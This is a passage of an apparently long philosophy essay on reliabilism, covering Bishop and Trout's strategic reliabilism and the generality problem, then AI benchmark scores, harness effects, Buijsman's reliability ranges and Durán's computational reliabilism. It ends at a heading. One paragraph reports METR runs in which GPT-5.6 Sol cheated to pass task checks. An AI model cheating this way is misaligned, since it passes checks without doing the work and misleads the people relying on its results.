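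## Does it help to rank reasoning strategies instead of judging single answers?

All the rules in the previous section are meant to identify the one process type that determines whether a particular belief is justified. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (2005), the philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout instead propose strategic reliabilism, a theory meant to help people reason better. They use it to rank ways of reasoning, not to define justified belief, and they don't mind if the ranking conflicts with philosophers' intuitions.

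They take as their model a branch of psychology that gives advice. In 1954, Paul Meehl reported on twenty experiments in which very simple prediction rules were more reliable than human experts. One such rule predicted the success of electroshock therapy from a patient's marital status, the length of the psychotic distress, and a rating of the patient's insight into the condition. It did better than the hospital's medical and psychological staff. A hospital can compare these two ways of predicting and choose one without deciding whether any single prediction is justified.

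### Reliability, robustness, cost and significance

Bishop and Trout (2008), in *Strategic Reliabilism*, explain the theory with the example of Susan, who has to predict which applicants will succeed in graduate school. She gives a lot of weight to letters of recommendation and almost none to the quality of the applicant's undergraduate institution. A colleague weighs the same evidence differently. Each has a reasoning strategy, a repeatable pattern of reasoning that can be ranked against others. One can compare the two strategies by applying both to a representative set of applicants and counting correct predictions.

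A strategy's reliability score is the share of its judgments that are true across what Bishop and Trout call its expected range. This range depends on which problems a person can expect to meet in her environment and which of those she is disposed to tackle with the strategy. Testing the strategy on a representative sample of these problems gives an observed score, which approximates the real score for that person in that environment.

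A good strategy is also robust, meaning reliable across a wide range of environments. Robustness has two parts, scope and consistency. Scope is the size of the set of problems the strategy applies to. Consistency is how evenly reliable the strategy is across groups of problems that the reasoner can tell apart before using it. Bishop and Trout call such a grouping a discriminable partition. Colour vision, for example, is generally reliable but less so under artificial light, and people can usually tell when the light is artificial. Someone who stops trusting their colour vision under artificial light gives up some scope and gains consistency.

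Good reasoning must also be efficient. Bishop and Trout weigh the time it takes to set up a strategy and use it on a problem against the benefit, which is true belief about significant matters. In the book they argue that some problems are objectively more worth tackling than others, but in the article they leave room for a subjective or practical view of significance.

### Ranking the ways to simplify 16/64

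The table compares five strategies, assuming a pupil is equally likely to meet each of the 360 two-digit fractions from the first section. As before, an answer is right if it equals the original fraction.

| Strategy | Fractions answered | Right answers | Reliability when used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing by the greatest common factor | 360 | 360 | 100% |
| Dividing by the greatest common factor while tired | 360 | 342 | 95% |
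| Recalling ten memorised results | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Striking only in the four fractions on a memorised list | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Striking any shared digit | 360 | 4 | 1.1% |

Dividing is clearly better than striking any shared digit. It applies to the same fractions and is right in every group, however they are sorted. Striking is right for 2 of the 48 fractions that share a 6, 2 of the 72 that share a 9, and none of the other 240. Striking is faster, but not by enough to make up for its errors. Suppose striking takes two seconds and dividing takes twenty. A pupil who strikes finishes all 360 fractions in 12 minutes but gets only 4 right, or one every three minutes. A pupil who divides takes two hours but gets all 360 right, or three a minute.

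A pupil who strikes only in the four listed fractions never makes a mistake but leaves 356 fractions unanswered. The pupil could answer those too by checking the list first and dividing whenever a fraction isn't on it. Like the mixed model in the first section, this pupil gets the same answers as someone who always divides, but takes a different amount of time. If checking the list takes one second per fraction, the pupil spends 360 seconds checking and saves 18 seconds on each of the four listed fractions, or 72 seconds in total, so always dividing is faster. The list would save time only if it contained more than one in 18 of the fractions the pupil meets.

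Other comparisons need a judgment about how bad errors are. Suppose the tired pupil's 18 slips all come among the last 36 fractions, late in the evening. The pupil can look at the clock before starting each fraction, so the late fractions form a discriminable group. Stopping early gives 324 right answers and no errors, while carrying on gives 342 right answers and 18 errors. If one error does as much harm as one right answer does good, the two strategies tie, because 342 − 18 = 324. If errors are worse than that, the pupil should stop early. Bishop and Trout acknowledge that trading scope against consistency takes judgment. They add that narrowing a strategy's range usually makes it harder to use, because the reasoner has to check whether each problem falls within the range. But they don't specify how many right answers it takes to make up for one error.

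The ranking also depends on how one states the problem. If an answer only has to equal the original fraction, a pupil who copies out each fraction unchanged is always right and faster than anyone who divides, so copying should rank first. If the answer has to be in lowest terms, copying works only for the 239 of the 360 fractions (66%) that can't be simplified. Striking drops from four right answers to three, because it turns 49/98 into 4/8, while dividing still gets all 360 right. Significance could help to choose between the two versions, since a teacher has a reason to want fractions in lowest terms and hardly any reason to want copies.

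### Should cost and significance count?

Ram Neta objects that strategic reliabilism is a "mongrel" theory because it mixes practical considerations into the evaluation of reasoning. He prefers what he calls Unsullied Reliabilism, which holds that good reasoning consists only in using reliable strategies. He thinks Unsullied Reliabilism is more probable to begin with, and that it remains more probable given the psychological evidence because that evidence supports both theories equally well.

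Bishop and Trout deny that the evidence is equal. The psychologists whose advice they want to explain tend to work on significant problems, such as diagnosing illness and predicting violence, and they prefer easier strategies when all else is equal. A theory that considers only reliability explains neither fact. This is a good argument for counting the effort a strategy takes, but a weaker one for counting the significance of the problem, because a psychologist who chooses to study diagnosis may be judging what is worth studying rather than what makes reasoning good.

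Neta also describes a brilliant, highly reliable epistemologist who works on insignificant problems and still seems to reason excellently. Bishop and Trout reply that her problems are significant to her, at least professionally. They counter with someone who reasons reliably about the distance between their shoelaces while falling down stairs and forgetting to eat. They don't think this person reasons as well as someone who works out how to avert a nuclear war. But they recognise that trading intuitions won't settle the dispute, so they appeal to what they call the Aristotelian Principle, the claim that people who reason better tend to get better results in the long run.

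Stich (2006), in a review also titled *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgement*, asks how anyone could know this. Bishop and Trout present the principle as an empirical claim, so testing it requires some way to identify good reasoning that doesn't depend on its results. They can't rely on intuitions about good reasoning, because many of the strategies they recommend conflict with those intuitions. Identifying good reasoning by the share of true beliefs it produces, and then checking whether it leads to better results, would assume that true beliefs are what make reasoning good, which is part of what the principle is supposed to support.

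Stich adds that false beliefs sometimes lead to better results. He cites research by Shelley Taylor and her colleagues in which unrealistic optimism helped patients with HIV cope better and slowed the progression of their infection. Bishop and Trout answer that their principle describes a tendency, which allows exceptions. They would still call the patients' optimism bad reasoning, but would accept that the patients' welfare can matter more than reasoning well.

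Alan Goldman (not Alvin Goldman, who introduced process reliabilism) raises another objection in his 2005 review of the book. Bishop and Trout tie significance to human well-being, and most people find it depressing that death is final. Alan Goldman argues that David Hume's brilliant essay on the immortality of the soul would therefore have to count as bad reasoning. Bishop and Trout reply that significance only helps people decide which problems deserve their attention. Once someone has taken up a problem, good reasoning means being as robustly reliable as their resources allow. This reply deals with the Hume case, but it also makes significance irrelevant when a marker compares two pupils working on the same fraction.

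Jonathan Weinberg raised a more practical objection: people can do the cost-benefit calculations for only a small set of tasks. Bishop and Trout grant that these calculations seem impossible in practice in many real-life situations, though researchers can test computer models against each other in restricted domains. They reply that other theories are no easier to apply. For example, it is extraordinarily hard to work out whether a belief coheres with everything else a person believes. That may be true, but being unable to do the calculations is a bigger problem for a theory meant for giving advice than for one that only defines justification.

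### Where the generality problem returns

Bishop and Trout list Conee and Feldman's paper among their references but don't discuss the generality problem. Part of that problem disappears if one only compares strategies in advance. A teacher deciding whether to teach division or striking already has a description of each method, so she doesn't need to classify a process token. The same is true of a hospital that adopts a written prediction rule. These cases resemble Conee and Feldman's example of starting an old car, where a list of methods made it clear which type the speaker meant.

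The problem returns when someone evaluates past reasoning. Bishop and Trout say that Susan's reasoning is better the more reliable her strategy is, and that we can describe this strategy "in rough terms" from her judgments and the reasons she gives. But "relying on letters" and "relying on letters from people she knows" could both describe what she did for one applicant, and the two strategies could have different scores. To evaluate beliefs as well, Bishop and Trout suggest adding the assumption that a belief's quality depends directly on the quality of the reasoning that produced it. A verdict on a single belief then depends on how we describe the strategy, just as in process reliabilism.

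Strategic reliabilism handles narrow types better than Beebe's rule, which scored every right answer 100% and every wrong one 0%. Under it, a narrow group of cases can be part of a strategy's range without being a separate strategy. If the pupil was disposed to strike any shared digit, the strategy scores 1.1%, even though it always works for the four lucky fractions. The theory also requires that groups be detectable in advance, which, like Salmon's condition, rules out sorting cases by their outcome.

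Many groupings still meet this requirement. If we sort the fractions by their shared digit, striking scores between 0% and 4.2% in every group, so it is fairly even and always bad. If we sort them by whether they are on the list of four, it scores 100% in one group and 0% in the other, which is as uneven as possible. Both groupings seem allowed, because the pupil can read the digits before striking. We could require the pupil to know that a group matters, which would rule out the list for a pupil who has never heard of these fractions. But then two pupils who strike in exactly the same cases could differ in consistency because of what they know, and someone would still have to choose among the remaining groupings.

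The expected range raises the same difficulty. If a teacher sets the four lucky fractions as often as all the others together, striking scores 50% in that classroom. The score drops back to 1.1% when the pupil moves to a class where all 360 fractions are equally common. The pupil's environment could be this classroom, the school or everyday life, and each can give a different score.

Alan Goldman's review gives a real example of an uncertain range. Bishop and Trout claim that interviews make admissions and hiring decisions less reliable, and call this one of the most robust findings in psychology. Goldman checked the four studies they cite. One from 1947 had mixed results for military training schools, two concerned only medical schools, and he couldn't trace the fourth. He suggests that interviews might better predict who will do well in sales or teaching. A low score for interviews at medical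 schools therefore doesn't show that a company should stop interviewing salespeople.

According to the same review, Bishop and Trout do allow people to depart from a successful prediction rule in some cases, such as when nobody has tested the rule on the subpopulation at hand. But everyone belongs to some untested subpopulation, such as left-handed patients born in March, so this exception needs a limit on which subpopulations count. The review instead criticizes Bishop and Trout for mostly considering only two policies, departing whenever one expects to do better and never departing, when one could also set a higher bar for departing.

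Bishop and Trout's advice about planning also involves choosing comparable cases. People tend to underestimate how long a project will take because they imagine each step going well and add up the times. Bishop and Trout recommend starting instead with how long "relevantly similar" tasks took in the past, then adjusting for anything unusual. A philosopher who has to write an article could look up how long similar articles took, or work out from a CV how many articles they finish in a year. The two records might suggest different deadlines, but either is probably better than imagining that everything will go smoothly. The advice can therefore help even if nobody can say exactly which tasks are relevantly similar.

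Finally, Bishop and Trout need process types to deal with strategies that people acquire by luck. If a brain lesion happens to give someone a reliable way of forming beliefs, Bishop and Trout don't count the resulting reasoning as excellent, because the mechanism must come from a "process-type" that tends to produce reliable mechanisms, such as normal development or good reflection. But suppose a pupil learned to divide fractions by copying the child at the next desk, who happened to be good at arithmetic. The pupil was both copying a neighbour, which is probably a poor way to acquire methods, and copying someone who is good at arithmetic, which is a good way.

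Buckareff (2008) argues in *Strategic Reliabilism and the Replacement Thesis in Epistemology* that strategic reliabilism is incomplete. He says it can't replace the standard theories because it can't address many of the core issues that make people interested in epistemology.

### Is the generality problem everybody's problem?

A year after his article with Trout, Bishop (2009) took up the problem directly in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*. He argues that reliabilists aren't the only ones who need a solution, though he doesn't offer one. People sometimes justify a belief by pointing out that they reached it by a reliable method. Bishop calls this reflective justification and thinks every plausible theory must allow it.

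His main example is Sandra, a doctor who has to judge whether a heart attack patient called Sam is at high risk of dying within 30 days. She uses a simple decision tree:

- If Sam's lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours is not above 91, he is at high risk.
- If it is above 91 and he is no older than 62.5, he is at low risk.
- If it is above 91 and he is older than 62.5, he is at high risk if he has sinus tachycardia, a type of fast heartbeat, and at low risk if he doesn't.

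Sandra knows that this model is more reliable than doctors' own judgments, and uses it to conclude that Sam is at low risk. Her belief seems justified because she knows that the model is reliable and that she used it. But her reasoning on this occasion is also an instance of many other types of reasoning, some unreliable. Bishop asks why the model's reliability should count rather than that of one of these other types. The question arises even for someone who rejects reliabilism, as long as Sandra's knowledge about the model is part of what justifies her belief.

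He contrasts Sandra with Paula, who spends from noon to 4:55 doing a few thousand simple sums for her checkbook and the next five minutes forming absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. Paula defends these beliefs as the product of a highly reliable process, the one that produced her beliefs between noon and five. If she got 3,000 sums right and formed ten false beliefs about her future, this process is 99.7% reliable. Her optimism is still unjustified, so a theory has to explain why Sandra may cite her method's success rate and Paula may not.

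Bishop considers several answers an internalist might give. One is that the model counts because Sandra decided to use it, but Paula also decided on her process. Another is that Sandra can reason by simple induction: most beliefs from this model are true, and this belief came from the model, so it is probably true. But Paula can make the same argument about her afternoon.

An internalist could also say that Sam's age, blood pressure and heartbeat justify Sandra's belief on their own, and that the model only helped her see this. Bishop replies that she may have relied on the model so heavily that she never looked properly for other evidence about Sam. He also describes someone who learns from a reliable expert on US history that Lincoln was the 16th president. This person may know almost nothing else about the order of the presidents, so the expert's reliability must be what justifies the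 belief.

The remaining answer is that some basic principle of justification picks out the heart attack model without mentioning reliability. Bishop points out that nobody has stated this principle, and that reliabilists could use it too if someone did. He imagines Andres, who naturally follows the same steps as the model when he reasons about heart attacks, but doesn't know what those steps are or how reliable they are. The principle can't depend on Sandra having chosen the model or knowing its success rate, because Paula also chose her process and knows its success rate. So it should pick out the same process for Andres, which is all a reliabilist needs. Bishop concludes that either the generality problem has a solution or no plausible theory of justification exists.

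Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, replies that some theories, such as evidentialism, avoid the problem. Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, hold that the quality of a person's evidence for a belief determines whether the belief is justified. Conee argues that an evidentialist can explain the justified beliefs in Bishop's examples without facing any similar problem. *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* also argues that evidentialism has no parallel problem, and counts this as a reason to prefer it to reliabilism.

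An evidentialist can treat a method's success rate as one piece of evidence among others. Sandra knows that the model is usually right and that it classed Sam as low risk, and she knows of nothing that makes him unusual. Paula knows that most of her beliefs that afternoon were true, but she also knows that those were about sums and her latest beliefs are not, so her evidence as a whole doesn't support her optimism. This is a good reply to Bishop's comparison, because he gives Sandra and Paula the same simple induction and leaves out what else they know. It also means an evidentialist doesn't have to pick one type and ignore the rest.

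A similar problem remains when success rates conflict. Suppose Sandra knows that the model is right for 95% of patients who exercise regularly but only 60% of patients with diabetes. Sam belongs to both groups, and nobody has studied their overlap. An evidentialist has to say how strongly this evidence supports the belief that Sam is at low risk. They can answer that the evidence is unclear and that Sandra should be less confident. A process reliabilist can't use that answer for Andres, who knows no success rates, so Conee seems right that the problem is worse for reliabilists.

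Evidentialists also face Comesaña's point that a person with excellent evidence may still believe something for a bad reason. The pupil who strikes out the sixes may know that 16 goes into 64 four times, yet believe that 16/64 equals 1/4 only because striking out the sixes leaves 1/4. An evidentialist marking the pupil's work doesn't need to know how often striking out digits gives the right answer, but still has to find out how the pupil reached this one.

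Evidence may not be enough even then. Kearl (2023), in *Evidentialism and the Problem of Basic Competence*, describes cases in which two people have the same evidence but seem justified in drawing different conclusions from it, merely because their competences differ. If this is right, a marker also has to say which competence matters. For 16/64 it could be skill with fractions, skill at finding common factors, or just familiarity with multiples of 16, and a pupil can have one of these without the others.

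## What is the process when the reasoner is an AI system, and over which cases is it scored?

A developer can have an AI model simplify the same fraction a thousand times, each from a fresh start, which a teacher can't do with a pupil. This makes success rates for AI systems easy to collect, but the score can change a great deal depending on what counts as the system and which cases are included.

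### Does the software around the model belong to the process?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports two best scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. Each score comes from a different harness, the software that shows the model the current state of the game, passes on its moves, and determines what it can see of earlier turns.

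ARC Prize's Standard harness works the same way for every company's models. The model can write notes and choose which to carry forward, but it loses the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts the earlier part of long conversations. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons.

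| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best score with the Standard harness is 62.7%, at max effort, and the best with the other harness is 99.9%, at high effort, so the two scores differ in effort as well as harness. At equal effort, the gap between the harnesses is 36 points at max and 45 at high. Effort affects the score a lot with the Standard harness and hardly at all with the other.

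Earlier tests of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, help to explain why. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

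Under Lyons's rule, Astra with one harness and Astra with the other are two process types, because a complete description of an algorithm includes what each step can draw on. Similarly, a pupil who has to hand in the rough paper after every line and may keep only a few notes follows a different procedure from one who keeps all the paper, even if they are equally good at arithmetic. Neither of Astra's scores belongs to the model alone, and a model can't play without a harness.

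ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions and the Provider Adapter to measure how a model performs with the features its developer built for it. Both aims are sensible, but comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best score is 62.7%, so Astra is still far ahead, but by about 55 points instead of 92.

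ARC Prize also tried a harness in which Astra could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes and others to handle combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, and notes that the human testers had no such tools. The Standard result likewise reflects the model and its notes together.

The user can belong to the process too. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a user rejects five of the ten wrong answers and none of the right ones. Of the 95 answers the user accepts, 94.7% are right. Users can also make results worse. In research on models that predict house prices, people who didn't know how such models work relied on them more for unfamiliar types of house, where the models did worse.

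Even with a fixed system, the result depends on what counts as success. The ARC-AGI-3 score, for example, compares the number of moves with a human baseline rather than just counting the games solved. People can solve all the games, yet OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored only 48% on the public ones.

Cheating makes this choice harder. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model completes tasks of that length half the time. In June 2026 its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how one counts the runs in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures gives a lower figure than counting them as successes. Leaving them out gives a figure that describes only how the model performs when it doesn't cheat, and a user can't arrange in advance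 to get only those runs. For someone who needs the work done, counting them as failures seems right, because passing a check by cheating doesn't complete the task.

### Reliable in ordinary use, unreliable over all inputs

Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, considers someone who can't see a picture and simply believes what an AI system says is in it. His argument has four steps:

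1. People can form justified beliefs in this way.
2. Over all possible inputs, hardly any such system is reliable.
3. No acceptable rule for choosing process types divides the process into finer types that would be reliable.
4. Process reliabilists should therefore measure reliability over only some of the inputs.

To support the second step, he first points out that most possible arrangements of pixels look like static, yet image classifiers usually have no way to answer "I don't know". Small changes to sensible pictures can also mislead classifiers, as when one labels a slightly altered picture of a yellow bus an "ostrich".

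Unusual but realistic pictures cause errors too. In a 2019 study, Alcorn and colleagues showed a classifier familiar vehicles in different poses. It classified all the typical poses correctly, but it mistook a motor scooter doing a wheelie for a parachute and an overturned school bus for a snowplow. It misclassified 97% of the possible poses. A system can also become unreliable because the world changes. When the covid-19 pandemic began, programs that flagged sudden purchases of garden equipment as possible fraud stopped working well because many honest customers had started buying it.

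The nonsense pictures are weaker evidence than the others, because a reliabilist needn't count every possible input equally. Alston's formula, for example, counts only situations like those people ordinarily meet. Developers similarly use a test set to estimate how likely a system is to be right about a case drawn at random from the same distribution as the test set, as Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. If static rarely occurs in that distribution, it has little effect on the score.

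Buijsman gives a better example of why ordinary cases shouldn't all be scored together. Some systems that classify faces as male or female were right about 99% of the time for white men but only 65.3% of the time for the group they did worst on, though all the faces were ordinary. If users were split evenly between these two groups, the overall accuracy would be about 82%, which would understate the accuracy for white men and greatly overstate it for the other group.

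Buijsman thinks the main rules for choosing types don't allow one to keep the full range of cases and divide the process into finer types. A user who simply trusts the system has the same evidence each time, namely the system's output. People would ordinarily describe the process as believing the AI, without mentioning the kind of picture. Under Lyons's rule, the user and the network follow the same steps for every picture, and whatever makes a picture hard for the network doesn't change how the user thinks. Beebe's rule does divide the process, but it keeps dividing until every type is either always right or always wrong.

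This is convincing for the user's part of the process but less so for the network's. Whether a network follows the same steps for a bus and a face depends on how one describes those steps, and finding out requires looking inside the network. Comesaña's rule also gives finer types than Buijsman suggests. Believing that there is a dog because the system outputs "dog" is a different type from believing that there is a hammer because it outputs "hammer". So the rule separates cases by the content of the belief, though not by the kind of picture.

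### How Buijsman fixes the range

Buijsman proposes two restrictions on the range of cases, the first of which concerns content. If the system labels a picture "hammer", the range includes cases in which it gives that label and cases in which that label would have been correct. One study found that classifiers' accuracy does vary by object, as they recognise teapots, cats and hammers well but screens and printers badly.

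Suppose a system is shown 100 hammers and labels 80 of them correctly, but also labels ten other objects as hammers. Under Buijsman's restriction, the range contains these 110 cases, and the system is right in 80 of them, or 73%. Of the 90 objects it labels as hammers, 80 are hammers, or 89%. Someone who has just been told that there is a hammer presumably cares more about the 89%, since missed hammers never lead to the belief that there is one. Buijsman wants to count the misses because a process that often misses hammers isn't good at detecting them. That is a fair point about the detector, but a process reliabilist who scores the beliefs a process produces has less reason to count them.

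Buijsman's other restriction is that the inputs must be similar to the actual one. He suggests measuring this with a distance function and gives an example from research on explaining AI decisions:

distance(x, x′) = sum over all features k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here x and x′ are two inputs, and MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how much that feature typically varies. If two loan applicants differ by five years in age and 6,000 euros in income, and the MADs are ten years and 12,000 euros, each feature contributes 0.5 and the distance is 1. Dividing by the MAD keeps income from outweighing age just because its numbers are larger.

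The range should be reasonably large and include only plausible changes. For example, a face may have a different nose but not a third eye. The choice of range must not depend on where the process succeeds. Buijsman uses such a range to answer Lyons's example of someone who adds instead of multiplying and so gets 2 × 2 right. If each number may differ from 2 by at most one, there are nine cases, and adding gives the right answer in only one (11.1%).

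We can try the same restrictions on the pupil who cancelled the sixes in 16/64. To keep the cases similar, we can let each of the digits 1, 6 and 4 change by at most one.

| Range | Fractions | Right | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the two-digit fractions | 360 | 4 | 1.1% |
| Striking gives 1/4, or the fraction equals 1/4 | 17 | 1 | 5.9% |
| Each digit changes by at most one | 18 | 2 | 11.1% |
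| Both restrictions | 3 | 1 | 33.3% |
| Only 16/64 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Striking counts as unreliable in every range except the last, so the proposal gives the right verdict. But the score rises from 1.1% to 33.3% as the range shrinks. Buijsman calls choosing the range's size a balancing act and doesn't say how small is too small.

The choice of features matters as much as the size of the range. A classifier mistook a dragonfly on a yellow shovel for a banana. The similar inputs could be other dragonflies, other insects on garden tools, or other pictures with a lot of yellow. Comparing pictures pixel by pixel doesn't settle this, because moving an object slightly to the left can change many pixels without changing what anyone sees. Choosing a process type raises much the same difficulty, and Buijsman grants that in theory one could describe every narrower range as a narrower type. But ranges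 centred on each input can overlap, whereas a rule like Lyons's puts each token into exactly one type. For example, picture A can be similar to B, and B to C, even though A is not similar to C.

The proposal also requires that success within the range not be an accident. Buijsman takes this requirement from Peter Graham and applies it to a case from David Henderson and Terence Horgan. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday, and it was yellow, so she now takes every yellow building for a barn. She happens to be in a region where all the yellow buildings are real barns and many other apparent barns are fakes, so her method works there by luck. Buijsman says an AI system's success on pictures like those it was trained on isn't luck, because training adjusted the system to get such pictures right.

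But training can also explain why a bad method succeeds. A well-known classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. If its training pictures and later pictures both show wolves in snow and huskies on grass, it will be very accurate, and its training explains why. Grote and colleagues call this shortcut learning. Buijsman leaves a full account of accidental reliability to future work, and such an account would have to establish whether the snow detector's success is accidental.

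His idea does suggest a practical test for memorisation, which is to alter familiar problems slightly and see whether the system's accuracy drops. The rotated vehicles were a test of this kind, and a marker could do the same with fractions. A model that has only stored the answer to 16/64 can't be expected to get 16/68 right, while one that divides by common factors should simplify both.

### Computational reliabilism

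Buijsman's proposal needs a record of how a system performs on similar inputs, but in science and medicine such a record is often incomplete. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) asks what else can show that a system is reliable. He extends computational reliabilism from computer simulations, where *Grounds for trust* applied it, to algorithms in general. In his definition, someone is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A reliable system gives true or scientifically valid outputs most of the time, over "an appropriate range of cases". Justification therefore doesn't require anyone to trace how the system computed a particular output.

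To judge whether a system is reliable, Durán looks for reliability indicators, which he sorts into three kinds:

- **Technical performance** includes accuracy, error rates, and checks of the system against independent data.
- **Scientific practice** includes the expertise of the people who build the system and how well it incorporates established theories and concepts.
- **Social construction of reliability** includes debate among scientists, attempts to replicate results, and checks against what else they know.

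Durán illustrates the need for more than technical performance with a neural network that Wu and Zhang presented in 2016. It sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" by facial features alone, and its AUC was 0.954. AUC is the probability that a system ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so Durán is wrong to take the score to mean that the network was right about 95% of the time. This mistake doesn't affect his main objection. The network used no theory of crime, whether social, psychological or legal, so he denies that its outputs justify believing that a person is a criminal.

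A strict process reliabilist might answer that only the success rate matters, so a network that picked out criminals would be reliable however little theory it contained. On this view, Durán's indicators are best understood as evidence about how the system would perform on other photographs. The lack of theory is a reason to suspect that the network relied on some peculiarity of the photographs it was given, as the snow detector did.

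A system called BenevolentAI illustrates the other two kinds of indicator. It combined biomedical data with known relationships between genes, diseases and drugs, and identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists then warned that the drug could make some patients more vulnerable to other viruses. Durán counts this debate as part of what makes the system reliable, because it helped establish when the system's suggestions hold.

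### Rare but serious errors

The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that even when a system has a high success rate, a rare but serious error can be reason enough to stop calling it reliable. He called such cases statistically insignificant but serious errors. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) describes a system that identifies crime suspects from their faces. Suppose it is right 9,999 times out of 10,000. The one error barely changes the success rate, but it sends the police after an innocent person.

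Durán accepts that this is a real problem for reliabilists and replies with four conditions for keeping, suspending or revising one's assessment. The first separates bad luck from a lasting fault. If the system makes the same serious error when run again under similar conditions, the error is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Rerunning a model can reveal a tendency to make an error, but when the model chooses its words partly at random, an error that doesn't recur is poor evidence of bad luck. Suppose a language model makes a serious error in 1% of its runs on the same question. After the error appears once, there is a 99% chance that a second run won't repeat it, and a 37% chance that none of a hundred further runs will, even though the tendency is a stable feature of the system.

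Another condition concerns changed circumstances. A system that recognises uncovered faces may fail when people wear surgical masks. Durán recommends suspending the judgment that it is reliable until the masks come off or someone adapts the system. He also requires people to give up an indicator when a better one undermines the belief in question. For the network that classified criminals, this means replacing facial measurements with indicators that fit established theories of crime.

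The remaining condition lets the scientific community overrule the other indicators. It is meant for cases where nobody had thought of the relevant check. For example, a program called NarxCare wrongly flagged a patient as a drug user because prescriptions for her pets were listed under her name. Durán thinks doctors should have compared the result with her medical history. He wants this kind of scrutiny only for critical cases, since checking every output would defeat the purpose of using the program.

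Durán's own example of the Ariane 5 rocket suggests that some of these errors are rare only because people count the wrong cases. The rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, failed because the horizontal velocity value was too large to store as a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767. The software had worked on every Ariane 4 flight, but Ariane 5 flew differently, and the same failure would presumably have occurred on any normal Ariane 5 flight. The software's reliability therefore depends on which rocket's flights are counted.

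The face recognition error is different if it is a one-in-10,000 event among ordinary photographs. Narrowing the range of cases won't remove it unless someone can tell in advance which photographs are risky. It seems simpler to report the success rate and the harm of each error separately, and to require a higher rate where errors do more damage. Humphreys would be right that a court needs to know more than the success rate to decide whether to rely on the system, but the system could still be reliable in the reliabilist's sense.

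Durán narrows the range for BenevolentAI, saying that it remains reliable for all cases except patients with weak immune systems. Excluding a group only after the system has failed on it can protect any system from criticism, and it is the kind of case-by-case choice that Conee and Feldman ruled out. The exclusion is reasonable as advice for the future, because doctors can usually identify these patients before prescribing the drug, but it shouldn't remove earlier failures from the system's record.

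### Which process do the indicators certify?

Computational reliabilism gives reasons to think that a system is reliable, but it doesn't specify which system to assess. Durán says that the process is broader than the algorithm and includes the social, technical and scientific context in which people design, use and maintain it. The process can therefore include the harness and the user, but this doesn't determine which harness or which users. A developer could collect good indicators of reliability for Astra with the Provider Adapter and then sell access to Astra with a different memory setup. Computational reliabilism also leaves open what the "appropriate range of cases" is and how to weigh conflicting indicators.

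Grote and colleagues raise the related worry that some of the indicators assume the field using a system already has settled standards for it, whereas AI systems often disrupt those standards. Judges, for instance, disagree about how far to rely on computer-generated risk estimates. Computational reliabilism may then presuppose the understanding of these systems that it is supposed to provide.

A developer can use Durán's indicators to record at least some of the missing choices. One of his examples specifies a method of face detection and requires that nothing cover the face. A developer could add the version of the model, the harness, the reasoning effort, the tools, and what users have to check. This would be enough to tell the two Astra results apart, and it would stop a hospital from assuming that results from elsewhere carry over. Durán suspects that this assumption was the problem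 with IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatments that had been successful in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched the local doctors' best diagnoses.

A detailed specification can still cover cases with very different success rates. For example, "uncovered faces in good light" includes both the white men whom the gender classifiers got right 99% of the time and the group they got right 65.3% of the time. Developers can report the two rates separately only if they think to divide the faces this way and then test both groups.

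## Can looking inside a model show which procedure it used?

A model that strikes out digits in the four fractions where this works and divides in the other 356 gives the same answers as a model that always divides. To tell them apart, a researcher can look inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this field, mechanistic interpretability, as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

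Each layer of a network turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another, and the last list gives the probabilities of the possible outputs. Researchers can read all these numbers, but they have no labels. To find out what they stand for, researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from a layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. For example, a probe could probably find the shared digit of 16/64 in a model that always divides, because the digit is part of the input. To find out what the network uses, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes.

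### Swapping an internal value

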